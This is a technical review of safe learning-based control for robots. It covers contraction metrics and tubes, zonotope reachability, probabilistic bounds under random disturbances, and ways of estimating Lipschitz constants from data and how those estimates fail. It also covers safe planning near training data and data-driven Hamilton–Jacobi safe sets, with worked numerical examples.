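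Few robots contract without feedback, but a controller can make them contract by comparing the actual state with the planned one and adjusting the action to reduce the difference. The Euclidean distance between the two states may still grow briefly, for example while a vehicle turns back toward its path. A *contraction metric* is a distance measure, possibly different at each state, under which nearby trajectories approach each other at every moment.

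In *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2021) train neural networks for the dynamics, the contraction metric and, in some cases, the controller. They then compute a *tube* around each plan, a region that the true system will not leave. Their method does not need as many controls as state variables, unlike an earlier planner that Knuth and colleagues built around one-step feedback.

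The difficulty is that the model's error depends on where the system goes. As the system drifts from the plan, it may move further from the training data, where the error can be larger, and the larger error pushes it further off. Feedback adds to this because it changes the action too. Chou and colleagues account for both effects by reducing the contraction rate:

effective rate = λ − L_r·√r·(1 + c).

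Here L_r is the Lipschitz constant of the model's residual, and r is the ratio of the metric's largest to smallest eigenvalues over the region, which measures how unevenly the metric weights different directions. The constant c bounds the controller's feedback per unit of deviation. The tube's width levels off if the effective rate is positive and the error along the plan stays bounded. If the rate is negative, the tube can grow exponentially, and only short plans are useful.

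In the published constants, λ is 0.09 for both a simulated car and a simulated quadrotor. The effective rate is about 0.03 for the car but about −0.06 for the quadrotor, so the quadrotor's guarantee depends on keeping plans short.

Chou and colleagues compared their tubes with simpler ones on 50 planning tasks for the car, 65 for the quadrotor and 10 for a simulated rope with 22 state variables. Each system stayed inside their tubes in every task. When the planner instead assumed that the model's error never exceeded its average training error, the car left its tube in 6 tasks and the quadrotor in 14. When the planner used the largest training error as the bound, the car stayed inside its tubes, but they were so wide that the planner failed in 19 tasks. The planner found no plans for the quadrotor with this bound. Even the largest training error was too small a bound for the rope, which left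 its tube in 6 tasks.

The Lipschitz bound failed when the planner could leave the region around the training data where the researchers had estimated L_r. The car then left its tube in 43 tasks and the quadrotor in all 65. Even inside that region, the guarantee is probabilistic, like that of Knuth and colleagues.

### Zonotopes and sets of models

A *zonotope* is a shape that avoids the wrapping effect for linear systems. It is defined by a centre and a list of vectors called generators, and it contains every sum of the centre and the generators, with each generator multiplied by its own number between −1 and 1. An upright square has two generators, one along each axis. The learner can apply a linear map exactly by transforming the centre and each generator. In the rotation example, the zonotope turns with the set and never grows.

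*Data-Driven Reachability Analysis from Noisy Data* (Alanwar, Koch and colleagues, 2021) uses the same construction for unknown models. If a system is linear but disturbances affect the data, many matrices could have produced the recorded transitions. The method encloses them all in a *matrix zonotope*, whose centre and generators are matrices. It then applies every matrix in it to the current set of states, adds the possible disturbances and repeats. As with the envelope, the model can differ at each step.

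For a nonlinear system with a Lipschitz constant, the method fits a linear model, encloses its errors at the recorded points in a box, and adds an allowance for the states between those points. *Online Data-Driven Reachability Analysis using Zonotopic Recursive Least Squares* (Naderi, Hegazy and Alanwar, 2025) updates the set of models while the system runs, giving older measurements less weight to allow for dynamics that change slowly.

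The allowance in the algorithm of Naderi and colleagues (2025) looks too small. If δ is the covering radius, f can change by up to L·δ in either direction between a state and its nearest observation, but the algorithm adds only L·δ/2 on each side. In practice, they suggest estimating δ from the gaps between neighbouring data points. This justifies the halving when there is one input variable, because every state between two points is within half a gap of one of them. In a two-dimensional square grid, however, the centre of a cell is about 0.7 gaps from the nearest point, so half a gap is not enough. The allowance also uses the Lipschitz constant of f instead of that of the linear model's residual, which can be larger.

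Zonotope methods for nonlinear systems also become very conservative over long horizons. *Data-Driven Reachability of Nonlinear Lipschitz Systems via Koopman Operator Embeddings* (Naderi, Hafez and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by adding functions of the state as extra variables. In one illustration, the next value of x₂ depends on x₁², and adding x₁² as a variable makes the system exactly linear. For most systems the result is only approximately linear, so the method compares the model's predictions over several steps with recorded trajectories and adds the range of the errors to its predictions. In two simulations and an experiment with a small racing car, the resulting sets were tighter than those of an earlier zonotope method, especially over longer horizons.

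The guarantee is less convincing for predictions several steps ahead. The method uses the one-step Lipschitz constant L to account for gaps between data points, however many steps ahead it predicts. But two trajectories that start δ apart can be Lᵏ·δ apart after k steps, so when L > 1 its error margin can be far too small.

Ordinary zonotopes are convex, so they fill in any dents in the true reachable set. *Data-Driven Nonconvex Reachability Analysis using Exact Set Propagation* (2026) uses more general shapes that can keep the dents, and tightens the sets as new data arrive. It covers linear and polynomial systems.

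### Random disturbances

Wind or uneven ground can change the next state in ways that the current state and action do not determine. The usual model is x' = f(x, u) + w, where w is a random disturbance. If w has a known maximum size, the earlier methods still work once the learner adds that maximum to ε in the recursion, or widens the envelope by it at every step. The learner also adds it to the noise bound, because each recorded transition includes a disturbance.

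A Gaussian disturbance has no maximum, so the set of possible next states is the whole state space. *Probabilistic Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Control Systems* (2024) instead uses a set that contains the state with high probability, such as 99.9 percent.

Liu, Jafarpour and Chen (2024), in *Probabilistic Reachability of Discrete-Time Nonlinear Stochastic Systems*, compare the random trajectory with the one that the system would follow without disturbances. They assume that the disturbances are independent, average zero and have tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. With probability at least 1 − α, the distance between the two trajectories after k steps is at most

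C·σ·√((L²ᵏ − 1)/(L² − 1)),

where C depends on the number of state variables and on α. If the learner instead picks a high-probability limit for each disturbance and assumes the worst case within it, the square root becomes (Lᵏ − 1)/(L − 1), the same factor as in the error recursion, and C becomes slightly larger. The table gives both factors after ten steps.

| L | Worst case at every step | Independent random disturbances |
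|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.5 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 1.2 | 26 | 9.2 |

The right-hand factors are smaller because independent disturbances partly cancel. At L = 1, the distance grows with the square root of the number of steps instead of in proportion to it. A model's errors may not cancel, because if it predicts too low a value throughout a region, its errors have the same sign at every step there. The learner must therefore keep the worst-case factor for ε, even when the disturbances are random.

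Liu and colleagues compute a reachable set without disturbances, by any valid method, and then enlarge it by the random distance. The resulting probability applies to each time step separately. To cover a whole plan of T steps, the learner can divide α by T. This widens the sets only a little, because C grows with the square root of log(1/α).

In *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, Nazeri, Badings and colleagues (2025) assume that f and the disturbance distribution are both unknown. They require only recorded transitions and a bound on the Lipschitz constant. The method divides the state space into cells. For each recorded transition, it uses the Lipschitz bound to limit where the system could have gone from any other state in the same cell under the same disturbance. Repeating this for many transitions gives lower and upper limits on the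 probability of moving from one cell to another. A planning algorithm then chooses actions assuming the least favourable probabilities within these limits. The resulting controller meets its goal with at least a stated probability, and this guarantee holds at a chosen confidence level. The goal can have no time limit, as when the system must eventually reach a target without ever entering a forbidden state.

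Random disturbances also make it harder to estimate a Lipschitz constant from data. Two transitions from almost the same state can end far apart, so the slope between them has no upper limit. In *Statistical Safety and Robustness Guarantees for Feedback Motion Planning*, Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2022) avoid these slopes by training a network to predict the largest combined effect of disturbance and model error at each state and action. They add a statistically estimated safety margin and use the total to compute tubes around plans, again with a contraction metric. The disturbances must be bounded, but the method doesn't need the bound in advance. It kept a simulated quadrotor and two real robots safe, while planners that ignored model error and disturbances did not.

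## Where the constant comes from

Every bound so far has used a given Lipschitz constant L. If L is too small, the true next state can fall outside the envelope, and the reachable sets may then be wrong too. Samari and colleagues point out that some constant exists on any closed and bounded region if the function is Lipschitz near every point of it. The learner still needs a numerical value for L to compute the bounds.

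### Physical laws and simulators

Engineers can sometimes derive L from a physical law without knowing every parameter in it. Gravity gives a pendulum of length l an angular acceleration of −(g/l)·sin θ, where θ is its angle from the vertical and g is 9.81 metres per second squared. The slope of sin θ is at most 1 in magnitude, so this acceleration changes by at most g/l per radian. An engineer who knows only that the pendulum is at least half a metre long can therefore set L to 19.62. This bound holds even at angles nobody has tried, but it fails if the pendulum can hit something, because the formula leaves out collisions.

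If the physics is too complicated for such a derivation, the engineer can run a simulator from any state, including dangerous ones, and measure how sharply its output changes. *MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems* (2025) does something similar while the system is operating. At every step, the method slightly changes one state variable of its dynamics model and computes a local constant for that variable from the resulting change in the predicted next state. This measures the slope at a single point, and the slope can be larger elsewhere. For example, the slope of the pendulum's gravity term is zero when the pendulum is horizontal and largest a quarter turn away. The paper leaves constants for the whole region to future work.

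An accurate simulator can also have the wrong Lipschitz constant. Suppose the real next state equals the simulated one plus a ripple of amplitude 0.01 that repeats every 0.02 units, as the magnets in an electric motor might cause. The simulator's error never exceeds 0.01, but the ripple alone has a slope of up to 3.1.

### Certified bounds on neural networks

If the learner's model g is a neural network, the learner can use the network's weights to bound g's Lipschitz constant with certainty, without new data. A network alternates matrix multiplications with simple nonlinear functions. The product of the matrices' spectral norms and the nonlinear functions' Lipschitz constants is a valid bound, but often very loose. For example, a network that computes max(0, x) twice and subtracts one copy from the other always outputs 0, so its smallest Lipschitz constant is 0. But each of its two matrices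 has a spectral norm of √2, so the bound is 2.

Tighter bounds take much more computation. Huang (2023) notes in *On the Theory of Lipschitz Continuous Machine Learning* that finding a tight bound is NP-hard even for simple networks, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Knuth and colleagues report that one method for tight bounds could not scale to their networks, so they estimated the networks' Lipschitz constants by sampling.

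Even a perfect certificate covers only the network g. It helps in the error recursion, where L_g determines how fast old errors grow. But the one-step error depends on the residual f − g, and analysing the network's weights cannot bound how sharply the real system f can change.

### The steepest observed slope

For the real system, the learner can estimate the constant from data. Every pair of observations has a slope, the difference between the outputs divided by the distance between the inputs. The smallest valid constant, L*, is the least upper bound of this slope over all pairs of inputs in the region. The observed pairs are only some of these, so if the measurements are exact, the steepest observed slope never exceeds L*. It is usually lower, because the learner is unlikely to have sampled exactly where f is steepest.

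In the running example, the learner has observed f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 0.9, so the only observed slope is 0.9. These data rule out L = 0.8 but not L = 0.9. Suppose the true function is 0.9x + 0.6·sin(πx). It gives the same two observations, so the data still don't rule out L = 0.9, even though the function's slope is about 2.8 at x = 0.

If a learner adopted L = 0.9, the envelope between 0 and 1 would shrink to the straight line 0.9x, and the learner would be certain that the system moves from 0.5 to exactly 0.45. In fact it would move to 1.05, which is forbidden. Whenever the learner uses the steepest observed slope as L, the envelope has no width between the two observations that produced that slope, so the prediction there looks exact but leaves no margin for error.

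If the envelope is computed with an L smaller than the true constant L*, the true next state can lie outside it by at most (L* − L) times the distance to the observation that set the violated limit. Dense data keep this distance short, which limits the error in a single step. Over many steps the error can compound, because an initial uncertainty grows by a factor of up to L* per step instead of L. If L* is 1.2 and the learner assumes 1, the true spread after ten steps can be six times what the learner calculated.

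The obvious remedy is to multiply the steepest observed slope by a safety factor. Huang traces this estimator to Strongin (1973) and finds that most later methods extend it, among those that assume no particular form for f. In the example, a factor of 2 would give 1.8, still well below 2.8. No fixed factor works for every function, because the sine term could have any height without affecting the two observations. In *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation*, Chakrabarty, Jha and colleagues (2019) avoid such estimators because they consider them "provably unreliable".

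Milanese and Novara instead fit a rough model, such as a small neural network, and use its largest gradient as L. They then choose a noise bound that, together with L, is consistent with the data, and compare candidates on separate calibration data. This works as a practical tuning procedure, but it doesn't guarantee that L is large enough, because a fitted model may smooth over a steep region with few data points.

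### Extrapolating from the largest slopes

A more principled way to add a margin is to study how the largest slopes are distributed and estimate where that distribution ends. Huang credits this idea to Wood and Zhang, who published it in 1996 for functions of one variable. Knuth and colleagues extended it as follows:

1. Draw a batch of pairs of inputs independently from the region, observe their outputs, and keep only the steepest slope in the batch.
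2. Repeat this for many batches to get a list of steepest slopes.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the list. Under this distribution, the probability that a batch's steepest slope is at most s is exp(−((γ − s)/α)^β) for s below γ, and 1 for larger s. The fitted γ is the estimate of L*.
4. Check the fit with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks at the largest gap between the fitted and observed cumulative distributions. If the test rejects the fit at the 5 percent level, the method returns no constant.
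5. Add a margin of Φ⁻¹(ρ)·ξ, where ξ is the standard error of the fitted γ, ρ is the desired probability that the estimate is large enough, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For ρ = 0.95, the margin is about 1.64 standard errors.

The choice of distribution comes from extreme value theory. If the distribution of a batch's maximum, suitably rescaled, converges as the number of independent draws grows, the limit must be one of three types. The Fréchet and Gumbel distributions have no upper bound. The reverse Weibull has a finite upper endpoint γ, so a good fit is evidence that L* is finite.

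But the theorem concerns the limit of infinitely large batches, and Knuth and colleagues state that the probability ρ is valid only in that limit. With a finite batch, "95 percent" is an approximation with an unknown error. The goodness-of-fit test cannot fix this, because it checks only the slopes in the sample.

A sample of slopes can greatly underestimate the Lipschitz constant if the steep region is narrow. Suppose f has slope 0.9 everywhere between 0 and 1 except on a stretch of length 0.001, where its slope is 5. A random pair has a slope above 2 only if the steep stretch makes up more than about a quarter of the distance between its points, which happens for about one pair in 72,000. A learner who draws 100 batches of 500 pairs has an even chance of never seeing a slope above 2, and could not infer the maximum of 5 from the slopes observed in that case.

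The margin also matters. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) describes a version that repeatedly draws pairs from a stored dataset and uses the fitted γ without a margin. Using no margin corresponds to ρ = 0.5 in Knuth and colleagues' formula, or roughly even odds. Resampling a stored dataset is another weakness, because the batches reuse the same transitions and none can contain a slope steeper than the steepest in the dataset.

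Researchers tested the same idea on neural networks, where its failures are easier to see. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) reviews CLEVER, a method that estimates how much an image must change before a classifier mislabels it. To estimate the Lipschitz constant, CLEVER samples the sizes of the network's gradients near the image and fits a reverse Weibull distribution to the largest ones. If the estimate is too low, the classifier looks more robust than it is. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) showed that this happens with networks whose gradients give little information about how the output changes. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replied that many random samples are likely to get outside a flat region, but conceded that networks containing a staircase-like function remained a concern. A safety guarantee needs more than a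 likely result, and physical systems have flat regions too. For example, a sticking valve does not move until the force on it is large enough.

Estimating fewer constants reduces the risk. *Data-Driven Incremental GAS Certificate of Nonlinear Homogeneous Networks* (2025), which certifies the stability of interconnected systems, needs four constants. It derives three analytically and estimates only the fourth from data, though that estimate also converges only in the limit.

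Strong and colleagues assume the constant is known and argue that this is reasonable because many methods exist to estimate it. But if the constant were estimated from random samples, their deterministic guarantee would become probabilistic, like that of Knuth and colleagues.

### Using every pair, and updating as data arrive

Chakrabarty and colleagues estimate the end of the distribution without assuming a reverse Weibull shape. They compute the slopes between pairs of stored transitions and apply *kernel density estimation*, which places a small smooth bump at each observed slope and adds the bumps together to form a density curve. The estimate of L* is the largest slope at which this curve exceeds a small threshold. The bumps extend past the steepest observed slope, so the estimate can exceed that slope by an amount that depends on the bumps' width and the threshold.

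They also assume that the region spanned by the data contains the steepest part of the function. Their example is 1.5·sin(q), whose slope is largest at q = 0, so the data must surround a point like 0. If all the data lay between q = 1 and q = 2, no observed slope could exceed 0.81, although L* is 1.5. The data alone would not reveal this, because a function whose slope never exceeds 0.81 could fit them equally well.

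Calliess deals with noise and with data that arrive over time. For a given noise bound e, the method takes the smallest L that passes the earlier pairwise test:

The estimated constant L̂ is the largest value of (|yᵢ − yⱼ| − 2e) / ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖ over all pairs, or 0 if every value is negative.

A new observation can raise this estimate but never lower it, and the learner only has to compare the new observation with earlier ones. Calliess calls the method *lazily adapted constant kinky inference*, or LACKI, because L̂ rises only as much as the data require. An engineer who knows a lower bound on L* can use it as the starting value for L̂.

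In one illustration, the errors reach 0.5 and the assumption is a Hölder condition with exponent 1/2. Subtracting 2e lowers the estimated constant from 128 to 2.4. A constant of 128 would make the envelope extremely wide.

The accuracy of the estimate then depends on the noise bound e. If the learner assumes too small an e, Huang warns, the estimate grows towards infinity as more data arrive. If e is too large, the estimate stays below L* however much data the learner collects. In the running example, suppose the true function is 0.9x, the measurements are exact, and the learner assumes e = 0.05. Two points a distance d apart then give an estimate of 0.9 − 0.1/d, which is at most 0.8 on the interval from 0 to 1, so the learner would not reach 0.9 even by measuring every point in the interval.

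LACKI nevertheless predicts well in the long run. Calliess proves that as the data fill a region, the midpoint prediction comes within 2e of the true function. In their work on Lipschitz interpolation, Huang and colleagues prove that the midpoint converges to the true function if the errors are random and bounded. Both results require only nearby data and an L̂ that stays finite, but they apply only to the midpoint. The envelope requires L̂ to be at least L*, and LACKI approaches L* from below. An envelope computed with L̂ may therefore exclude the true next state at any stage of learning, so a safety argument needs an added margin.

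### How many samples estimation needs

To be certain that the margin is large enough, a learner needs a limit on how narrow a steep region can be. A bound K on the second derivative provides one, because it limits how fast the slope can change. In one dimension, if two neighbouring observations are a distance h apart and the slope between them is s, the slope of f anywhere in the gap is at most s + K·h/2.

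With K = 0.6, the two observations in the running example imply that f has a slope of at most 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2 between 0 and 1. This would justify the learner's original assumption on that interval. Eleven evenly spaced observations with slopes of 0.9 would lower the limit to 0.93.

By the same reasoning, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Estimating L* to within ε requires samples spaced roughly ε/K apart. A region with side length M then needs about MK/ε samples along each axis, or about (MK/ε)ᵈ in total for d inputs (state variables and actions together).

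Huang, Roberts and Calliess (2023), in *On the Sample Complexity of Lipschitz Constant Estimation*, prove that no method can do fundamentally better. Any estimator that is accurate to within ε for every function with second derivatives bounded by K needs at least a constant times (MK/ε)ᵈ exact observations. This holds even if the estimator chooses each observation after seeing the earlier ones. With Gaussian measurement noise of variance σ², the required number for small ε grows in proportion to

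σ²·Mᵈ·Kᵈ⁺²·log(MK/ε) / εᵈ⁺⁴.

Huang's proof of this second rate assumes random inputs and is about finding a point where the gradient is nearly as large as possible. The table gives the factor by which the number of samples must grow to halve the error, ignoring the logarithm.

| Number of inputs | Exact observations | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 32 |
| 3 | 8 | 128 |
| 8 | 256 | 4,096 |

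Even a modest robot, with six state variables and two actions, has eight inputs.

Huang points out that with Gaussian noise, estimating the steepest slope of f takes asymptotically as many samples as estimating all its partial derivatives everywhere. The learner has to examine the whole region to rule out a steeper part. Even though L is a single number, it is easier to obtain than f only when an engineer can get it from another source or can accept a generous overestimate.

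Huang and colleagues also propose an estimator that attains both rates. It divides the region into cells, fits a linear regression to the observations in each cell, and takes the steepest of the fitted gradients. The regression averages out the noise, so the learner doesn't need to know a noise bound. Computing time grows linearly with the number of observations, whereas it grows quadratically for methods that compare every pair. On test functions with at most three inputs, the pairwise methods needed slightly fewer samples but more computing time.

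If the n observations are exact, adding a margin proportional to MK/n^(1/d) to this estimate gives a constant that is certain to be large enough. If they are noisy, a larger margin makes the constant large enough with a chosen probability. Both margins require K, so the learner must already have a limit on how fast the slope changes to be sure of a limit on the slope itself. The data cannot confirm K either.

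### Samples that must already be safe

Estimating L also seems circular. Under a hard safety requirement, the learner may try an action only if the next state is certain to be safe. That certainty requires L, which the learner can estimate only by trying actions.

The sampling requirements make the problem worse. Knuth and colleagues need independent samples from the whole region they plan to use, which a single trajectory does not provide. Samari and colleagues note that several data-driven methods require repeatedly starting the system from chosen states. The steepest part of the region is often also the most dangerous. An aircraft responds gently to its controls in normal flight and abruptly near a stall, so measuring the largest slope would require flying near a stall, which a cautious pilot avoids.

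The usual reply is that the information can come from elsewhere. Chakrabarty and colleagues use data from earlier experiments to estimate the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics that their linear model leaves out. They use this estimate to compute an initial controller that keeps the system stable with the same probability that the estimate is valid, and only then begin learning on the real machine. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* also treats the constant as prior knowledge, which a stored dataset can supply.

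Engineers can estimate the constant from old records only if those records cover states near the forbidden ones. Operators normally keep a machine away from its limits, so a factory's archive may contain thousands of hours of gentle behaviour and nothing near the forbidden states. A simulator can cover those states, but someone has to show that its slopes match the real ones. Engineers can also collect dangerous samples where failure does little harm, for example by flying a drone on a tether above a net, although the tether may change the dynamics.

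A third method starts in a region already known to be safe, estimates L there and expands outwards. The constant measured inside the region may not hold outside it. If the learner has a bound K on the second derivative, it can calculate a constant for a wider region, because the slope can rise by at most K per unit of distance. For example, if L = 0.9 is valid up to x = 1 and K = 0.6, then L = 1.2 is valid up to x = 1.5. Without K or a similar limit, no number of samples from inside the region can guarantee that the first step outside is safe.

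The circularity objection therefore holds for a learner that starts with only the ability to act. Engineers rarely start with so little, so the objection does not rule out Lipschitz methods in practice. But the final guarantee can be no more reliable than the archived data, simulator or physical argument that the first constant came from.

### Systems with no finite constant

Some systems have no valid L, however large. One example is a ball that hits the floor at 2 metres per second, rebounds at 80 percent of its speed, and is observed at fixed intervals. Released from one height, it lands just before the next observation and is moving upwards at 1.6 metres per second. Released from very slightly higher, it is still falling at about 2 metres per second. The velocities differ by about 3.6 metres per second, so the slope is about 3,600 per second if the heights differ by a millimetre, and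 about 3.6 million per second if they differ by a micrometre.

More data then make the estimate worse, because pairs of points on either side of the jump get closer together and give steeper slopes. The extreme-value method can detect the jump. Near it, the probability of a very steep slope falls off so slowly that the distribution of the batch maxima approaches a Fréchet distribution, which has no upper limit. The goodness-of-fit test should therefore reject the reverse Weibull if there are enough samples, and the method then returns no constant. If there are few samples, the test may pass because no pair lies close enough to the jump.

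Gradient-based estimators can fail without warning. A staircase function has a slope of zero everywhere except at its jumps, where it has no gradient, so sampling gradients gives an estimate of 0 even though the function has no finite Lipschitz constant.

If the engineer knows where the jump is, the learner can treat each side separately. For the ball, steps with a bounce and steps without one would each have their own set of observations and their own constant. Where it is unclear which case applies, the learner must allow for both. Calliess also mentions increasing the noise bound to cover the part of the function that violates the assumption. A jump of size J then adds J/2 to e and widens the envelope by J everywhere. This is tolerable for a little play in a gearbox but useless for the ball, because its velocity would be uncertain by 3.6 metres per second even far from the floor.

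Switching can look like a jump in the dynamics when the recorded state is missing a variable. A thermostat might turn a heater on at 19 degrees and off at 21. At 20 degrees the heater may be on or off, so the same recorded temperature can lead to two different next temperatures. No finite Lipschitz constant fits both observations, because the slope between them has zero in the denominator. If the learner also records whether the heater is on, each setting can have its own finite constant.

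Random noise has the same effect, but the same remedy doesn't work, so the method of Knuth and colleagues requires deterministic dynamics. With noisy data, the learner can instead subtract a noise bound, as LACKI does, or average out the noise with a regression. Both approaches estimate the Lipschitz constant of the underlying function, so the learner must still account separately for the noise in the next step.

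## Turning the bounds into safe plans, controllers and exploration

With a valid L, a learner can compute the worst outcome of any action, but it still has to choose which actions to take. The simplest approach is to plan one path from a start to a goal and provide guarantees only for that path.

### Planning close to the data

Knuth and colleagues built a planner that uses the model-error bound from the section on the next state, ε = L_r × covering radius + largest training error, where L_r is the residual's Lipschitz constant. The planner searches for a path with a learned neural network model, g, and uses only states and actions where g's error is at most ε.

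These states and actions form a *trusted domain*, the union of balls of radius r around training points. The researchers first drop training points where the model's error is unusually large, because the largest remaining error contributes directly to ε.

The planner keeps the predicted path inside a shrunken domain, made up of the points in the trusted domain that lie at least ε from its edge. This margin is needed because the true system can land up to ε away from the prediction, and the bound no longer holds outside the trusted domain. Checking whether a point belongs to the shrunken domain is hard in general, because several overlapping balls may jointly cover the point's surroundings. The planner instead accepts a point if it lies within r − ε of at least one training point.

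This test accepts something only if r is larger than ε. The covering radius of the trusted domain is at most r, so

r − ε ≥ (1 − L_r)·r − largest training error.

If L_r is below 1, the right-hand side is positive for every r above (largest training error)/(1 − L_r). If L_r is 1 or more, the error bound can grow as fast as the balls, so larger balls may not help, and the algorithm reports failure. A shorter time step can reduce L_r because less model error builds up within one step.

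The model g(x) = 0.8x from the running example has L_r = 0.2 and a largest training error of 0.1, so r must exceed 0.125. With r = 0.5, the planner accepts points within 0.3 of the observations at 0 and 1, which excludes the state 0.5. With r = 0.8, it accepts points within 0.54 and can pass through 0.5, but the larger r raises ε from 0.2 to 0.26 and requires L_r to be valid over a larger region.

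### Removing the error at every step

To stop errors from compounding over a long plan, Knuth and colleagues use a feedback law that cancels the old error in one step. They give the model the form g(x, u) = g₀(x) + g₁(x)·u, which is linear in the action. Suppose the plan calls for the state xₖ now and xₖ₊₁ next, but the system is actually at x̃ₖ, within ε of xₖ. The controller solves

g₀(x̃ₖ) + g₁(x̃ₖ)·ũₖ = xₖ₊₁

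for a new action ũₖ. According to the model, this action puts the system exactly back on the plan. The model is wrong by at most ε, so the system ends up within ε of xₖ₊₁. The argument then repeats, so the tracking error never exceeds ε, however long the plan is.

The planner has to make sure in advance that a suitable action exists for every state within ε of xₖ. It uses Lipschitz constants L₀ and L₁ for g₀ and g₁, which limit how much the equation can change over that ball. The correction to the action is then at most

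G·(L₁·ε·‖uₖ‖ + L₀·ε) / (1 − G·L₁·ε),

where G, the norm of the pseudo-inverse of g₁(xₖ), measures how much action it takes to move the next state by one unit. The planner rejects a step if the denominator is not positive or if the corrected action could exceed the actuators' limits. For g(x, u) = 0.8x + u and ε = 0.2, the correction is at most 0.16. If the actuator accepts values from −1 to 1, the plan may use only those from −0.84 to 0.84.

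The published test leaves a margin of ε around each planned state–action pair, but during execution the state can be off by ε and the action can also differ from the plan. The true pair may then be more than ε from the planned one and outside the trusted domain. Including the action correction in the margin would fix this, and the later tubes of Chou and colleagues allow for the changed action.

The search grows a tree of states from the start state by trying random actions. It keeps a new branch only if the branch stays near the data, the correction exists and no obstacle lies within ε of the new state. The planner also checks that the controller can keep returning the system to the plan's final state. If it can, the system stays within ε plus the goal tolerance of the goal indefinitely.

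### What the planning experiments found

Knuth and colleagues tested the planner in simulation. They chose each of the three Lipschitz constants to be large enough with probability 0.975, so the overall guarantee holds with probability of about 0.93. The baseline was a random-tree planner that used learned models without any of the checks. The table gives the largest tracking error under feedback.

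| System | Training points | Further points for estimating L_r | ε | Worst error | Baseline's worst error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-variable system | 9,000 | 1,000 | 0.215 | 0.199 | 15.2 |
| Quadrotor | 9 million | 1 million | 0.134 | 0.008 or 0.011 | 153 |
| Seven-jointed arm | 2,475 | 275 | 0.111 | 0.038 | 1.27 |
| Arm avoiding a table | 15,266 | 1,696 | 0.111 | 0.107 | Not given; it hit the table |

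The paper gives two values for the quadrotor, 0.008 in its tables and 0.011 in its text. With either value, the bound was at least 12 times the worst error. For the two-variable system and for the arm near the table, the worst error came within about 7 percent of the bound.

Both the trusted domain and the feedback mattered. When the researchers ran the two-variable plans without feedback, the system drifted out of the trusted domain, and the largest error averaged 12.8. Feedback without a trusted domain could increase the error. On the quadrotor baseline, it raised the average largest error from 4.3 to 10.6, because the model was so inaccurate away from the data that corrections based on it pushed the system further off course.

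The quadrotor avoided every obstacle in 500 runs with different plans, and the arm did so in 20 runs. For the arm, the planner checked only random configurations within ε of the plan, so a collision was possible in principle. These runs are also weak evidence for the 93 percent probability, which concerns the samples used to estimate the constants, because all 500 quadrotor runs shared one set of estimates. The arm's first estimate used only 275 samples of a function with 14 inputs, far too few to rule out a narrow steep region.

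The method also requires deterministic dynamics and at least as many actions as state variables. An ordinary car doesn't meet the second condition because it has only two actions, steering and acceleration, while its state includes at least position, heading and speed. The simulated quadrotor meets it because its six actions directly set how its position and orientation change. A real quadrotor would not, since it has only four rotors and its state also includes its velocities.

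### Safe sets from recorded velocities

A plan keeps the system safe along one path, so changing the goal requires a new plan. A safe set is more flexible because the controller can take any useful action while the system is well inside the set, and has to focus on keeping it there only near the edge.

For a known system, engineers can compute the largest safe set by *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability*. This method gives each state a value V, the smallest safety margin that the system will have over a chosen period if the controller acts as well as possible. States with V ≥ 0 are safe. The calculation works backwards from the end of the period, and at each state it needs the fastest rate at which any action can raise V. In continuous time, where f gives the velocity, this rate is

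H(x, p) = the largest value of p·f(x, u) over all actions u,

where p is the gradient of V. The function H is the *Hamiltonian*, and the dynamics enter the calculation nowhere else.

Choi, Strong and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data*, replace H with a lower bound computed from recorded velocities. Suppose action uᵢ produced velocity vᵢ at state xᵢ. If the controller repeats uᵢ at another state x, the velocity differs from vᵢ by at most L·‖x − xᵢ‖. In the worst case the whole difference acts against the controller, so V rises at a rate of at least

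p·vᵢ − L·‖x − xᵢ‖·‖p‖.

The method computes this number for every observation and uses the largest. The true H is at least as large, because the controller could choose uᵢ and may have a better action available. The computed V therefore never exceeds the true V, and every state the method certifies belongs to the true safe set. The calculation also supplies a controller, which applies the action from the observation with the largest guaranteed rate.

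Here, each observation gives the controller a possible action, and one good action is enough, whereas in the envelope the observations together limit the result of a single action.

Suppose a cart moves along a track and must not go beyond 1 metre. At 0.5 metres, full reverse gave a velocity of −0.6 metres per second, and L is 1.5 per second. At 0.9 metres, full reverse therefore gives a velocity of at most −0.6 + 1.5 × 0.4 = 0, so the controller can hold the cart at or below any position up to 0.9 metres. If full reverse also gave a velocity of −0.3 metres per second at 0.8 metres, the same calculation extends the safe set to the 1-metre limit.

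Engineers can narrow the bound if they know more about the system. Choi and colleagues allow a separate constant for the effect of each state variable on each velocity component, use known speed limits, and insert any known part of the dynamics exactly. On randomly generated polynomial systems, all their computed sets lay inside the true ones. Tighter constants and more data generally made the sets larger.

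Later versions replace the Lipschitz assumption. Oh and colleagues use a Gaussian process, while *Data-Driven Hamiltonian Under Parametric Uncertainty* (2026) assumes the dynamics are linear in a set of unknown parameters. The second approach needs no Lipschitz constant and gives a bound that holds with a chosen probability, but it applies only to systems of that form.

### Noise, wind and estimated velocities

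Choi and colleagues assume exact measurements and no disturbances. Bajelani, Strong and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Direct Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Safe Set Computation under Measurement Noise*, remove both assumptions. If measured states are off by at most σₓ, measured velocities by at most σᵥ, and disturbances have size at most d, the velocity at x under action uᵢ lies within

L·(‖x − xᵢ‖ + σₓ) + 2·L_d·d + σᵥ

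of the measured velocity, where xᵢ is now the measured state and L_d limits the effect of the disturbance. The factor of 2 is there because a gust may have helped as much as possible during the recording and may hinder as much as possible later.

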